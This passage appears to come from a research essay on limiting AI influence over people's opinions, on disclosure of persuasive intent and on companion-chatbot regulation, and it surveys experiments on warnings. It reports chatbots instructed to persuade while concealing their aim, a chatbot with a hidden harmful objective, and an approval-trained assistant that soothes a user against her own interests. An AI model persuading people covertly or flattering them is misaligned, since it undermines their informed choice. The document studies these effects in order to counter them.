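The experiment tested quick judgements of faces in a laboratory, which are very different from changes in someone's values. The bias passed only once from people to a model and on to new people, who ended up a little below the model's 65%. That pattern fits people gradually adopting the model's bias and then stopping. Showing the snowball effect that Glickman and Sharot describe would require at least one more round, with a model trained on the people whom the first model had biased. Gradual accumulation isn't always harmful, because people who worked with an accurate model made better judgements.

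### Many systems and many people

A limit on each system does not limit the total influence on a person who uses several. If Nadia uses ten apps and each is allowed to shift her opinion by 0.05, together they could shift it by 0.5. Enforcing a joint limit would require a shared record of her opinions and what had changed them, which she might reasonably consider worse than the influence.

Even with such a record, it can be hard to divide the responsibility. Suppose two news apps show Nadia the same misleading story, and either showing would have been enough to convince her. Each app has no influence when compared with a world in which only the other app existed. Both operators could therefore truthfully report a distance of zero, even though her false belief came entirely from their apps. To avoid this, a regulator would have to measure both apps against a baseline in which neither shows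 the story.

Small shifts also add up across people. An assistant with 10 million users might move each of them by one point on a 100-point scale, which most plausible limits would easily allow. If one in a hundred of those users votes differently as a result, that is 100,000 votes. Human persuaders tend to push in different directions, so their effects partly cancel out, whereas a model with a leaning pushes everyone the same way. GPT-4o did this in Frantzi and colleagues' experiment on feminism, even when it had no assigned stance.

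A population can also lose variety while individuals benefit. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which access to generative AI improved people's creative work but made the results more alike. A limit on how far each person moves would not necessarily prevent this, because many small moves towards the same point can still reduce variety.

A separate limit on the average shift across all users would deal with the voting example, though not with the loss of variety. It would also be easier to enforce than a limit for each person, since experiments measure average shifts much better than individual ones.

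### Which baseline, and how to measure the distance

With inaction as the baseline and δ_max set to zero, Kanwal and Tran's cap comes close to forbidding all influence. Designers can relax this ban gradually by raising δ_max, which is better than having to choose between forbidding all influence and allowing all of it. But someone still has to choose the value of δ_max, and a limit loose enough to allow a good therapy chatbot would also allow some bad ones.

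Random content is an obvious baseline for a feed, which has to show something. It removes the recommender's choices but still reflects those of whoever filled the catalogue. If 70% of a platform's political videos favour one party, a random feed will favour it too, and the resulting drift in users' views will count as natural. Random items may also bore people so much that they leave, in which case the baseline is a feed few of them would have kept watching.

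Kanwal and Tran's human-tutor baseline for teaching systems allows large changes, but a system can differ from a tutor by teaching less as well as by teaching more. Suppose a human tutor would raise a pupil's understanding by 10 points in a term. An AI tutor that raises it by 18 is 8 points from the baseline, while one that teaches her nothing is 10 points away. A cap of 9 on this distance would forbid the useless tutor and allow the excellent one, and a cap of 7 would forbid both. For teaching systems, it would make more sense to limit only the changes that a good tutor would avoid, but that rule would depend on a judgement about quality as well as on distance.

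An operator can also weaken a limit by moving the baseline. If a company compares each new version of its assistant only with the previous one, a cap of 5 points per version allows a total shift of 60 points over 12 versions, and no single comparison shows it. The baseline should therefore stay fixed for much longer than the interval between updates.

After choosing a baseline, the operator needs a way to measure the distance between preferences, d, which Kanwal and Tran's formula leaves open. If a list of numbers represents someone's preferences, d can be the straight-line distance between two lists. If a set of probabilities represents them, such as a 70% chance of choosing the salad, d can be a standard statistical measure of how far apart two such sets are. Where nobody can observe preferences directly, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what people would choose in a fixed situation. For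 example, an operator might offer users the same six articles every month and record which ones they pick.

The studies of intention questions suggest that repeated questions can themselves change people, so the operator should ask the same questions of a control group that gets the baseline, such as a random feed. The difference between the groups would estimate how far the system moves people on average.

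This works for large shifts but poorly for small ones. Suppose people's answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, the operator needs about 9,800 people in each group. For a 0.1-point difference, it needs about 980,000. Measuring each person beforehand would reduce these numbers, but halving the difference to be detected would still quadruple them. So auditors, like users, have trouble catching a slow drift, and an operator can verify a tight weekly rate limit only by waiting until the drift has grown.

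A survey of this kind can't show how far the system has moved Nadia in particular, because nobody can observe how she would have answered if she had never used it. Carroll and colleagues' learned model would estimate this movement for each user, but with errors like the one in which a value of 8.2 was estimated as 5.0.

### Reminders and limits on time

Limits on exposure avoid most of these problems, because a company can count hours without knowing what anyone believes. Lawmakers have started to regulate time spent with companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, but they mostly require reminders rather than limits.

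The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires chatbot operators to show a notice by default, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, to users they know are minors. The notice "reminds the user to take a break" and must also state that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the law. An earlier version of the bill, according to the committee's analysis, would have required operators to notify users of any age every three hours, and to take reasonable steps against rewarding them at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. That second duty would have addressed a cause of long sessions, whereas a reminder arrives after the session has become long.

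New York's rule, *Section 1702 Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025), covers users of all ages. The operator must give a notice at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. But the notice only has to state that the user is not communicating with a human, and need not mention time or suggest a break.

China's rules for services that offer continuing emotional interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. According to the full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 18 requires providers to remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the provider must also remind them prominently that an AI is producing the conversation. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for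 AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists both reminders as duties towards users who show such signs. But the translation puts the two-hour reminder in a separate sentence without that condition, so that reminder appears to apply to all users.

The Chinese rules also contain something closer to a real limit. Providers must offer a mode for minors with settings that restrict how long they can use the service. When a user of any age asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. Providers may not make psychological control or addiction a goal of the service, and the rules forbid inducing emotional dependence by excessive flattery, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) also reports. A large company could easily afford the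 fines, which reach only 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) in serious cases, or twice that if someone's life or health suffers. Regulators' power to order a company to stop providing the service is a much stronger threat.

In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, the New York legislator Alex Bores argues that people start to treat a chatbot as human even when they know better, and that a regular reminder interrupts the process of becoming attached. This is plausible, but it isn't evidence that the reminders reduce attachment or use. A company could test it by randomly assigning users to get a reminder every hour or every three hours, then comparing how much time they spend with the chatbot and how attached they feel after a few months.

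These intervals are far too long to limit persuasion, whatever such a test found about attachment. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a single nine-minute political conversation was enough to move opinions, and thirteen of those would fit into the two hours before the first reminder under the Chinese rule. Someone who talked to a companion for an hour and fifty minutes four times a day might never see that reminder, because the rule counts continuous use rather than the daily total.

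The Chinese rules also exclude question-answering services, work assistants and educational tools that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, so Nadia's political chatbot could well fall outside them. The exclusion makes sense for education, since a pupil who spends three hours on fractions has probably used her time well. But it also shows that hours of use are a poor measure of how a system affects its user.

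## Transparency about intent: the ethical arguments

The reminders that California and New York require tell users that they are talking to a machine, but not what its operator wants from them. So a user can know that her chatbot is an AI and still assume it is a neutral source.

### What an operator can disclose

Suppose that the rival party pays for Nadia's chatbot. The operator could tell her any of five things:

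- Identity: she is talking to an AI.
- Sponsor: the rival party pays for it.
- Aim: the party wants it to win her vote.
- Method: it picks arguments that fit the worries she has mentioned.
- Moment: the message in front of her, about hospital waiting times, is one of those arguments.

Transparency about intent, strictly speaking, means disclosing the aim. The sponsor and the method are separate facts, and an operator can disclose any of the three while withholding the rest. A banner naming the party would reveal the sponsor and let Nadia guess the aim, but she would not know that the chatbot brought up hospitals because she had mentioned her mother's operation. The operator of a wellbeing app could describe the app's aim and method in detail without disclosing that an insurer funds it.

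The most important fact to tell Nadia depends on why she should know. *Transparency and nudging*, a review of experiments, notes that different reasons for transparency can call for different disclosures. If Nadia trusts the chatbot too much, the sponsor's name may help her most. If she wants to resist a particular attempt to influence her, she needs to recognise it as it happens.

### Being ready to defend an influence in public

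The debate on nudging started from a much weaker requirement. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein endorse the philosopher John Rawls's publicity principle, which in its simplest form forbids a government to choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. Their practical reason is that exposure could embarrass the government. Their moral reason is that a government with policies it could not defend publicly treats its citizens as tools.

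The principle concerns only what an operator could say if challenged, so it does not require anyone to disclose anything. The developer of Alice's assistant might well pass, because it could sincerely announce that its product relieves people of worry about their health. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, object that the principle is compatible with straightforward paternalism. This seems right, because people who are sure they know best are usually happy to defend what they do.

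Hansen and Jespersen also point out that, in particular cases, Thaler and Sunstein ask for more than their own principle requires. Thaler and Sunstein want governments to be open about changing the default for organ donation, and happy to reveal their methods and motives when they choose persuasive wording. They would object to subliminal advertising even if a government announced it beforehand, because people can't see it and so can't monitor it.

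### Announcing a type of influence or each instance

In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) explains why subliminal images seem worse than a rearranged cafeteria. A government could announce either type of influence in advance, but they differ in whether people can notice the single instance, which Bovens calls a token. A customer can see that the fruit comes first in the line today, but a viewer cannot notice a picture of a happy carrot-eater spliced into a television programme. If voters allowed such images, the government could also insert advertisements for itself before the next election without viewers noticing.

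Bovens requires only that a watchful person be able to recognise each nudge and the intention behind it. He does not demand a sign beside the fruit in a cafeteria, which might weaken the effect. The requirement protects the minority who never wanted the policy, since they can unmask the nudge and complain. Official watchdogs with special equipment would not be enough, because people want to be able to check for themselves.

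Nadia's chatbot is hard to judge by this test. She can read every word it writes, so nothing about it is subliminal. But a customer in the cafeteria sees the whole counter, including the cake, whereas Nadia sees only the arguments the chatbot selected, not what it left out or what it told her neighbour. However watchful she is, an honest conversation that happens to go badly for her old party looks much like one designed to convert her. An auditor could find the pattern by comparing thousands of conversations, but Bovens thought that sort of watchdog insufficient.

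Hansen and Jespersen use a more specific test, calling a nudge transparent if the people it affects can reasonably work out its intention and means as a result of the nudge. Their 2013 paper combines this definition with a distinction between nudges that engage reflection and those that change automatic behaviour. *Notes on the limits of nudge*, a later revision, adds that people must also be able to infer who is responsible.

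| | People can work out the aim and means | People cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Engages reflection | "Look right" painted on London streets | Describing a treatment's risks so as to steer the patient's choice |
| Changes automatic behaviour | Relaxing music while passengers board a plane | Road stripes that make drivers feel they are speeding up |

Hansen and Jespersen classify the nudges in the right-hand column as manipulation. A chatbot that persuades Nadia with selected arguments mostly belongs in the upper right cell, because she thinks hard about the premises but can't see why the chatbot chose them.

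The classification is harsh on doctors, who have to choose some wording when they describe risks. Hansen and Jespersen raise much the same objection to Thaler and Sunstein's demand for visibility. A designer who knows that invisible details affect people must either ignore those details and neglect the people, or use them and break the rule. Doctors can partly avoid this problem by giving patients both the survival rate and the death rate, and an AI assistant could easily do this every time. Presenting both versions is much harder when the influence comes from the order of posts in a feed or the choice of which topic to raise first.

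### Resisting an undisclosed influence

The ethical test may be whether people can resist an influence, regardless of what they know about it. Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, requires that a nudge leave all the options open and that the person can easily resist it if she does not want to go along. She must be able to become aware of the pressure and to stop herself from giving in to it, and nothing in the situation may seriously undermine either ability.

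People can resist a nudge without its being disclosed. Saghai cites psychological evidence that people can notice a mismatch between what they want and what they are about to do, even if nobody has told them they are being influenced. For example, someone who really wants cake tends to notice that she has picked up an apple. De Marco and Douglas also defend this view in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*.

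Disclosing an influence does not guarantee that people can resist it. Saghai describes a television advertisement for a medicine in which a monotonous voice lists the side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people. The company has disclosed the side effects, but the pictures make them hard to take in. A chatbot could do the same by mentioning its sponsor in the middle of a warm and flattering message. Saghai lists tiredness, stress, distraction and deference to authority among the things that weaken resistance, and a lonely person using a companion app late at night may be affected by several of these at once.

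The test has a serious gap for influence on values. Saghai holds that easy resistibility does not apply when someone has no preference and cannot derive one from what she already wants, because she has no contrary wish to act on. A teenager who forms her first political opinions in conversation with a chatbot is in roughly this position, since she has no earlier opinions that would let her notice a mismatch. Disclosure matters more to her than to an adult with settled views, because it may be the only thing that prompts her to consult other sources before she makes up her mind.

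### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum give secrecy a more central role. On their account, manipulation is hidden influence, which the person affected is unaware of and could not easily discover if she tried to understand what was affecting her decision. Once she knows that somebody is trying to steer her, she can weigh that fact along with everything else, and the decision remains hers. If they are right, a disclosure that she takes in ends the manipulation rather than just reducing it.

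Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, replies with cases of open manipulation. A father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there. He knows this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels the trip. In another case, an employee wants to beat a recovering alcoholic to a promotion, so he drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness until she relapses. He makes no secret of his purpose. In a third, an expert in online marketing sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why they appear but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

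Susser and colleagues answer that such pressure is coercion if the target could not resist it, and that if she could, she acted on bad reasons that were still her own. This preserves their definition but makes it less useful for deciding what to permit. The recovering alcoholic's colleague wronged her, whatever we call what he did, and his openness did not make it better.

Klenk's other objection is about who is responsible. If manipulation must be successfully hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride has manipulated him only if the buyer fails to notice, even though the salesman did the same thing either way. Klenk worries that regulators who accept this view will find it easier to teach the public to spot tricks than to stop companies from using them.

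Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator chooses a method to get someone to do, think or feel something, without caring whether the method reveals any reasons the person has for it. The father chose guilt because it works, and would have chosen it even if it showed his daughter nothing about the risks of New York. Klenk does not treat all manipulation as wrong, and suspects that parents of small children often use it permissibly, so the definition alone is not enough to decide when manipulation is acceptable.

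### Would the influence survive disclosure?

A common argument against secret influence runs as follows:

1. If an influence would stop working once the person knew about it, it works only because she does not know.
2. An influence that works only because she does not know lacks her agreement.
3. An influence that lacks her agreement is illegitimate.

Bovens gives an example that supports the second step. People buying a new car tend to add an expensive radio, though they would never spend that much on the same radio the next day. When someone points out this inconsistency, they typically try to correct it, so they do not accept whatever moved them as a reason for the purchase.

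The argument also explains what is wrong in Bob's case. If the system told ordinary Bob that it was showing him conspiracy theories so that he would become a believer and keep watching, he would presumably leave. If Diana's trainer told her that it nudges her because she wants to get fitter, she might be annoyed but still go for a run. So disclosure can separate two cases with identical payoffs, which the two simple rules could not do. But it has to come early, because after his conversion Bob might read the same statement and be grateful.

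But an influence can stop working after disclosure even when the person doesn't object to it. Suppose a sleep app plays a tone that has no effect of its own, and its users sleep better only because they expect to. If the app told them so, the benefit would disappear. The real problem there might be that the app deceives its users, but Bovens has an example without any deception. A person on a diet rearranges her own fridge so that the carrots are at the front. She approves of the arrangement, yet Bovens thinks it works best when she isn't thinking about it or has forgotten it. Paying attention to the arrangement can weaken its effect even though she still wants it to work.

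Hansen and Jespersen think Bovens exaggerates how often disclosure stops a nudge from working. A sticker beside a light switch that reminds people to turn off the light works because they understand it. Hansen and Jespersen argue that disclosure mostly undermines nudges whose ends people do not share, so it would be a useful filter. Whether they are right is partly an experimental question, but the fridge example shows that the filter will sometimes remove a harmless nudge.

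The opposite error, accepting an illegitimate influence because it survives disclosure, is more dangerous. A companion app could display a permanent notice that its operator earns more when users stay longer, while its character pleads with a lonely user not to leave. He may read the notice, believe it and stay anyway, just as the daughter cancelled her trip. Whether an influence survives disclosure is therefore evidence about its legitimacy, but not proof either way.

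Asking whether people would object to an influence if they knew about it would be more informative than asking whether it would still work. The dieter would not object to her fridge, but the car buyers apparently would object to their radios. Someone has to ask before the influence takes effect, because Bob's lack of objection after he has been converted means little. Diana could agree in general that her trainer may arrange her reminders without explaining each one. She would then know the type of influence but would not be told about each instance. Whether such an agreement is good enough depends on what counts as informed consent.

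### When nobody intended the influence

Most of these accounts assume that the influencer has a purpose, which it can reveal or hide. Saghai defines a nudge as an intentional action. Hansen and Jespersen want people to be able to reconstruct the intention behind a nudge. Klenk allows that a recommender system might itself be an agent of manipulation, but doubts that unintended hidden influence counts as manipulation.

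Alice's assistant does not fit, since nobody meant it to soothe her into giving up her diet. If the developer honestly disclosed its intent by saying "We train this assistant to keep you satisfied," Alice would learn nothing about the risk to her diet and might even be reassured. A company can therefore meet a duty to disclose its intent because it never looked into how its product affects people.

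Asking the assistant why it soothed her is not a reliable substitute. It could give a fluent explanation, but that explanation would come from the same training as the behavior and may not describe what caused the behavior.

It is better to disclose the training objective than the developer's motives, because the objective is a fact about the system that an outsider could check. Alice would learn that her own approval drives the assistant's behaviour, and a well-informed user might infer that the assistant will tend to say what users like to hear. But knowing the objective would not let anyone predict an accidental leaning, such as the one Frantzi and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

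Klenk's idea of carelessness captures part of what goes wrong here. A company that trains a model to win approval, and never checks whether the model does so by giving people good reasons, shows the disregard he attributes to manipulators. His definition still requires an aim, though. It covers a recommender fairly well, because the operator aims for clicks, but it covers a model's accidental political leaning much less well, because nobody was aiming at anything.

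### Disclosing predicted effects

An operator could instead disclose its system's likely effects on people. Saghai gives a reason for this in discussing health campaigns, which may affect vulnerable groups more strongly than their designers intended. Those who run a campaign are responsible for all its reasonably predictable effects, intended or not.

A notice for Alice might read, "In our trial, people who used this assistant for three months worried less about their health and ate slightly worse than people who did not use it." This doesn't mention intention, but Alice can act on it, for example by switching off the assistant's dietary advice or asking her doctor instead. To be meaningful, the notice has to state the baseline, the outcome, the period and how much the results varied between people.

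Such notices would also have weaknesses. The company can report only the effects it has looked for, and it has a motive to look for flattering ones, so someone else should choose which outcomes to measure. Detecting small shifts takes very large trials, and before a trial ends, the company may have released a new version of the model that behaves differently. The forecast could also influence people. Someone who reads that most users grow calmer may grow calmer because she expects to, while another user may be annoyed by the forecast and resist the assistant even when it is right.

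Nadia also cannot tell from a predicted effect whether the influence is manipulative. A good tutor and a skilled propagandist might both truthfully report that they change most people's minds. She would need to know the method too, or at least that an independent auditor had examined it. Still, an operator that has an aim can disclose it along with the expected effects. If there is no aim, the effects are the only useful thing left to tell her.

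### What companies and the EU require

Two AI developers have published rules for their own models that bear on undisclosed influence. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes models that are honest and avoid deception, and treats it as a warning sign if a model is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. This test resembles the publicity principle, applied to a single conversation instead of a government policy, and has a similar limit. It can catch an influence that the model identifies as shameful, but not one that nobody has recognised as an influence. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

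OpenAI published a new version of its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company has reorganised the guidance around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of these, honesty and transparency, requires a model to give a true account of its knowledge, actions and uncertainty. Another, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

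Human agency is the more demanding of the two. A chatbot could persuade Nadia using only true statements, and answer truthfully whenever she asked what it was doing, yet leave her less able to think the matter through. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec also forbade the model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The document sets out how the models should behave, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI itself, its production models do not yet fully reflect it.

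Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions hold. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so.

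The words "or the effect" mean that the ban could cover a system like Alice's even if the provider did not intend to distort anyone's behaviour. But the word "purposefully" makes it arguable whether the ban covers a manipulative habit that emerged from training. The ban has no exception for disclosed techniques, so a notice would not by itself exempt a system that met all the conditions. The requirement of significant harm rules out many cases. Alice's worsening diet might qualify, but it would be hard to show that Nadia's change of party harmed her or anyone else.

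Article 50 covers disclosure, and the Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as its starting date. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The article also covers labelling AI-generated content and telling people when an emotion recognition system is being used on them. It does not require an operator to reveal a persuasive aim. Other laws, such as those on political advertising, may require the rival party to identify itself as the sponsor of Nadia's chatbot, but Article 50 entitles her only to learn that it is a machine, which she already knew.

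## What disclosure does to persuasion in experiments

If Nadia's chatbot opened with a notice that the rival party wanted it to win her vote, she might resist its arguments or be persuaded anyway. Researchers have tested many kinds of notice on thousands of people. Some made no difference, while one set of warnings removed more than three quarters of the persuasive effect.

### Telling people that the speaker is an AI

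*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI model, others saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, although nearly 95% of the people who saw one believed it.

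In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a label in live conversations. In the last week of July 2026, just before the disclosure duty in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect, they randomly assigned 1,500 British adults to three groups. Everyone talked with the same chatbot, which the researchers introduced as outreach from a campaign promoting a policy. They instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence, and to hide that goal. They chose 60 policies on which chatbots had been especially persuasive in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

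The first group saw no disclosure. The second saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge before the conversation and a banner throughout it. The third saw the same badge, but their card also warned that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and to conceal that aim. The card named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted part of the instructions.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the first group, 13.1 in the second and 6.3 in the third. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could rule out any effect of the AI label larger than 3.7 points in either direction, which is good evidence that the label had almost no effect.

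This is probably because people didn't need the label to know they were talking with an AI. Even in the group without a label, at least 98% knew afterwards that they had talked with an AI, and almost 30% falsely remembered seeing a label. A label could still matter in a social media feed, where readers often can't tell who or what wrote a post.

### Telling people about the aim

The fuller disclosure halved the chatbot's effect, and it was estimated to reduce persuasion on all 60 policies. People who saw it argued back more in their heads, thought the conversation more manipulative and felt about 5 points colder towards the chatbot. They did not become significantly angrier or cut the conversation short, and they wrote slightly more messages than the first group (3.4 against 3.0).

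It is less clear which part of the disclosure did this. All three groups knew that a campaign was behind the conversation. The third group also learned what the chatbot's instructions were and that it was hiding them, and people may discount a campaign's arguments simply because it concealed its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they tested the disclosure only as a whole. A campaign that disclosed its aim and had nothing to hide might lose less than half its effect.

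A much vaguer warning can work about as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a political conversation, some participants saw a short text explaining that operators can prompt AI models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. The warning reduced the shift in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). When the results were pooled in points, the reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

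In the second experiment, some people also learned which side their chatbot would take. This specific warning reduced the shift by 3.5 points and the general one by 3.2. The experiment was too small to rule out a meaningful difference between the two warnings, since each estimate could be anywhere from about zero to almost 7 points. But if general warnings do work as well, that would be useful, because a browser or a school can give one without the operator's help.

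Warnings during the conversation reduced persuasion the most. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that labelled manipulative messages, highlighted the wording, named the tactic (flattery or false scarcity, for example) and explained what hidden incentive it might serve. Their beliefs shifted 78% less than those of people without the interface. In an earlier interview study, a participant described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how", a feeling the labels made clearer.

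Besides making a disclosure, this interface explains how the chatbot's objective could harm the user, which comes close to arguing the other side. Part of the 78% may therefore be due to ordinary counter-persuasion.

### When the AI is correcting a mistake

In all these political experiments, people could reasonably have ended up on either side. Disclosure looks less attractive when the AI is right.

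Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, took the AI conversations that had reduced belief in conspiracy theories and changed one feature at a time. In the standard version, GPT-4 answered believers with evidence, and their belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100. When participants first read that the AI would try to persuade them that their theory was untrue, belief fell by 9.1 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from the standard result. When the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

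Removing the evidence reduced the AI's effect by about two thirds, while disclosing its aim reduced it by perhaps a sixth and possibly not at all. The second figure is very uncertain because only 132 people received the disclosure. The experiment could reliably detect only reductions of at least 6 to 7 points, more than half of the whole effect. The disclosure was also gentle, since the researchers asked participants in the next sentence to remember that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental".

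In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that a harsher warning reduced persuasion more clearly. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to persuade participants of the economists' view without fabricating evidence or deceiving anyone.

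Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that the model's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger warning added details of the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever belonged to the opposing party. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, by 0.93 after the milder warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one. The milder and stronger warnings reduced the correction by 23% and 28% respectively.

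Among people who had held their misconception strongly, 34% of those who got no warning gave it up completely, compared with 22% of those who got the stronger warning. As in the British experiment, the warned participants argued more instead of withdrawing.

### Autocomplete, shopping and medical images

AI can also influence people without openly arguing with them. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) asked 2,582 people to write short essays, many of them with an AI whose suggested continuations the researchers had biased. Someone who began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view" might see a suggestion that it should be illegal on constitutional grounds.

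In the first experiment, on standardised testing, people who wrote with the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that the shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. It was also larger than the shift among people who read the same arguments as a list, so something about writing with the assistant added to the arguments' effect.

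The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 participants weeks before the second experiment. They warned some participants about the bias before the task and debriefed others straight after it. Neither measure reduced the shift in opinions.

The warning may have been too weak. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* compares it to the familiar disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes. About three quarters of the people who received AI suggestions thought they were reasonable and balanced.

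A more prominent disclosure did little more to reduce persuasion in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book to receive, and randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When a chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when it actively promoted them. When it promoted them after a warning, with a "Sponsored" label on each, 55.5% chose one, a drop of 5.7 percentage points that was not statistically significant.

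Salvi and colleagues also offered people a dollar in exchange for their book, once before revealing which titles were sponsored and once afterwards. The share who kept the book dropped by about 5 percentage points after the reveal in the groups that had faced active promotion. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, which suggests many of them had not taken in what the labels meant.

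Warnings worked better when people could check the AI's answers themselves. In Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted pictures of tissue by whether dark or light cells predominated, as if diagnosing a disease. They classified 60 pictures with advice from an AI that kept making the same kind of mistake, then 25 without it. In the first experiment, with 175 students, people who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its mistakes less, and repeated them less when working alone, than people who read that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about error and bias also helped in a second experiment. In a third, people who had AI advice and a warning still made more errors than people who had no AI.

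Earlier studies of nudging found that disclosure often leaves the influence intact. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, had people fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating which medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. One option was already selected. This default still affected choices whether the researchers pointed it out beforehand or afterwards, when people could revise their answers. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018), in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, found that a default contribution to climate protection kept its effect when they disclosed its likely influence, its purpose or both.

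### Does disclosure filter out bad influence?

Hansen and Jespersen hoped that disclosure would mostly disable nudges toward ends people reject. A related hypothesis is that evidence-based persuasion should keep its force after disclosure, while other influence should lose much of it. If that were true, regulators could require disclosure everywhere to weaken tricks without weakening good arguments.

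| Experiment | What people learned | What the influence relied on | Reduction in the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Tactics and hidden incentives | Emotional manipulation | 78% |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Aim, instructions and concealment | Selected facts | About 50% |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI may persuade and select information | Factual and emotional appeals | 48% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison, stronger warning | Bias towards the opposing party | Arguments for economists' consensus | 28% |
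| Salvi and colleagues | Promotion of certain books | Sales talk for randomly chosen books | About 17%, not significant |
| Costello and colleagues | Aim | Evidence against a conspiracy theory | About 16%, not detectable |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Bias in the suggestions | Biased autocomplete | None found |

The figure for books compares the loss of 5.7 percentage points with the 34.4 that active promotion had added.

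The conspiracy experiment fits the first prediction. The economic experiment counts against it, because the AI had instructions to stay truthful and disclosure still reduced its effect by more than a quarter. The two results may not conflict, however. The estimated effect of disclosure in the conspiracy experiment ranges from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 2.5, and a 28% loss would be about 3 points, well within that range. The conspiracy experiment is therefore weak support for the hypothesis, while the economic experiment is fairly strong evidence against it.

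The book and autocomplete experiments contradict the second prediction. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so the chatbot's enthusiasm gave readers no reason to think these books would suit them better than others. Yet disclosure reduced the chatbot's influence by about the same proportion as it reduced the effect of debunking conspiracy theories. Both estimates are rough, but if disclosure filtered out unfounded influence, it should have reduced the first effect much more than the second.

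Orchinik and Rand come closest to testing the hypothesis directly, because their first experiment randomly assigned the chatbot to use either facts or emotional appeals. They found no significant variation in the warning's effect across topics and strategies. This is further evidence against the hypothesis, although a test across 32 estimates could easily miss a moderate difference between two of them.

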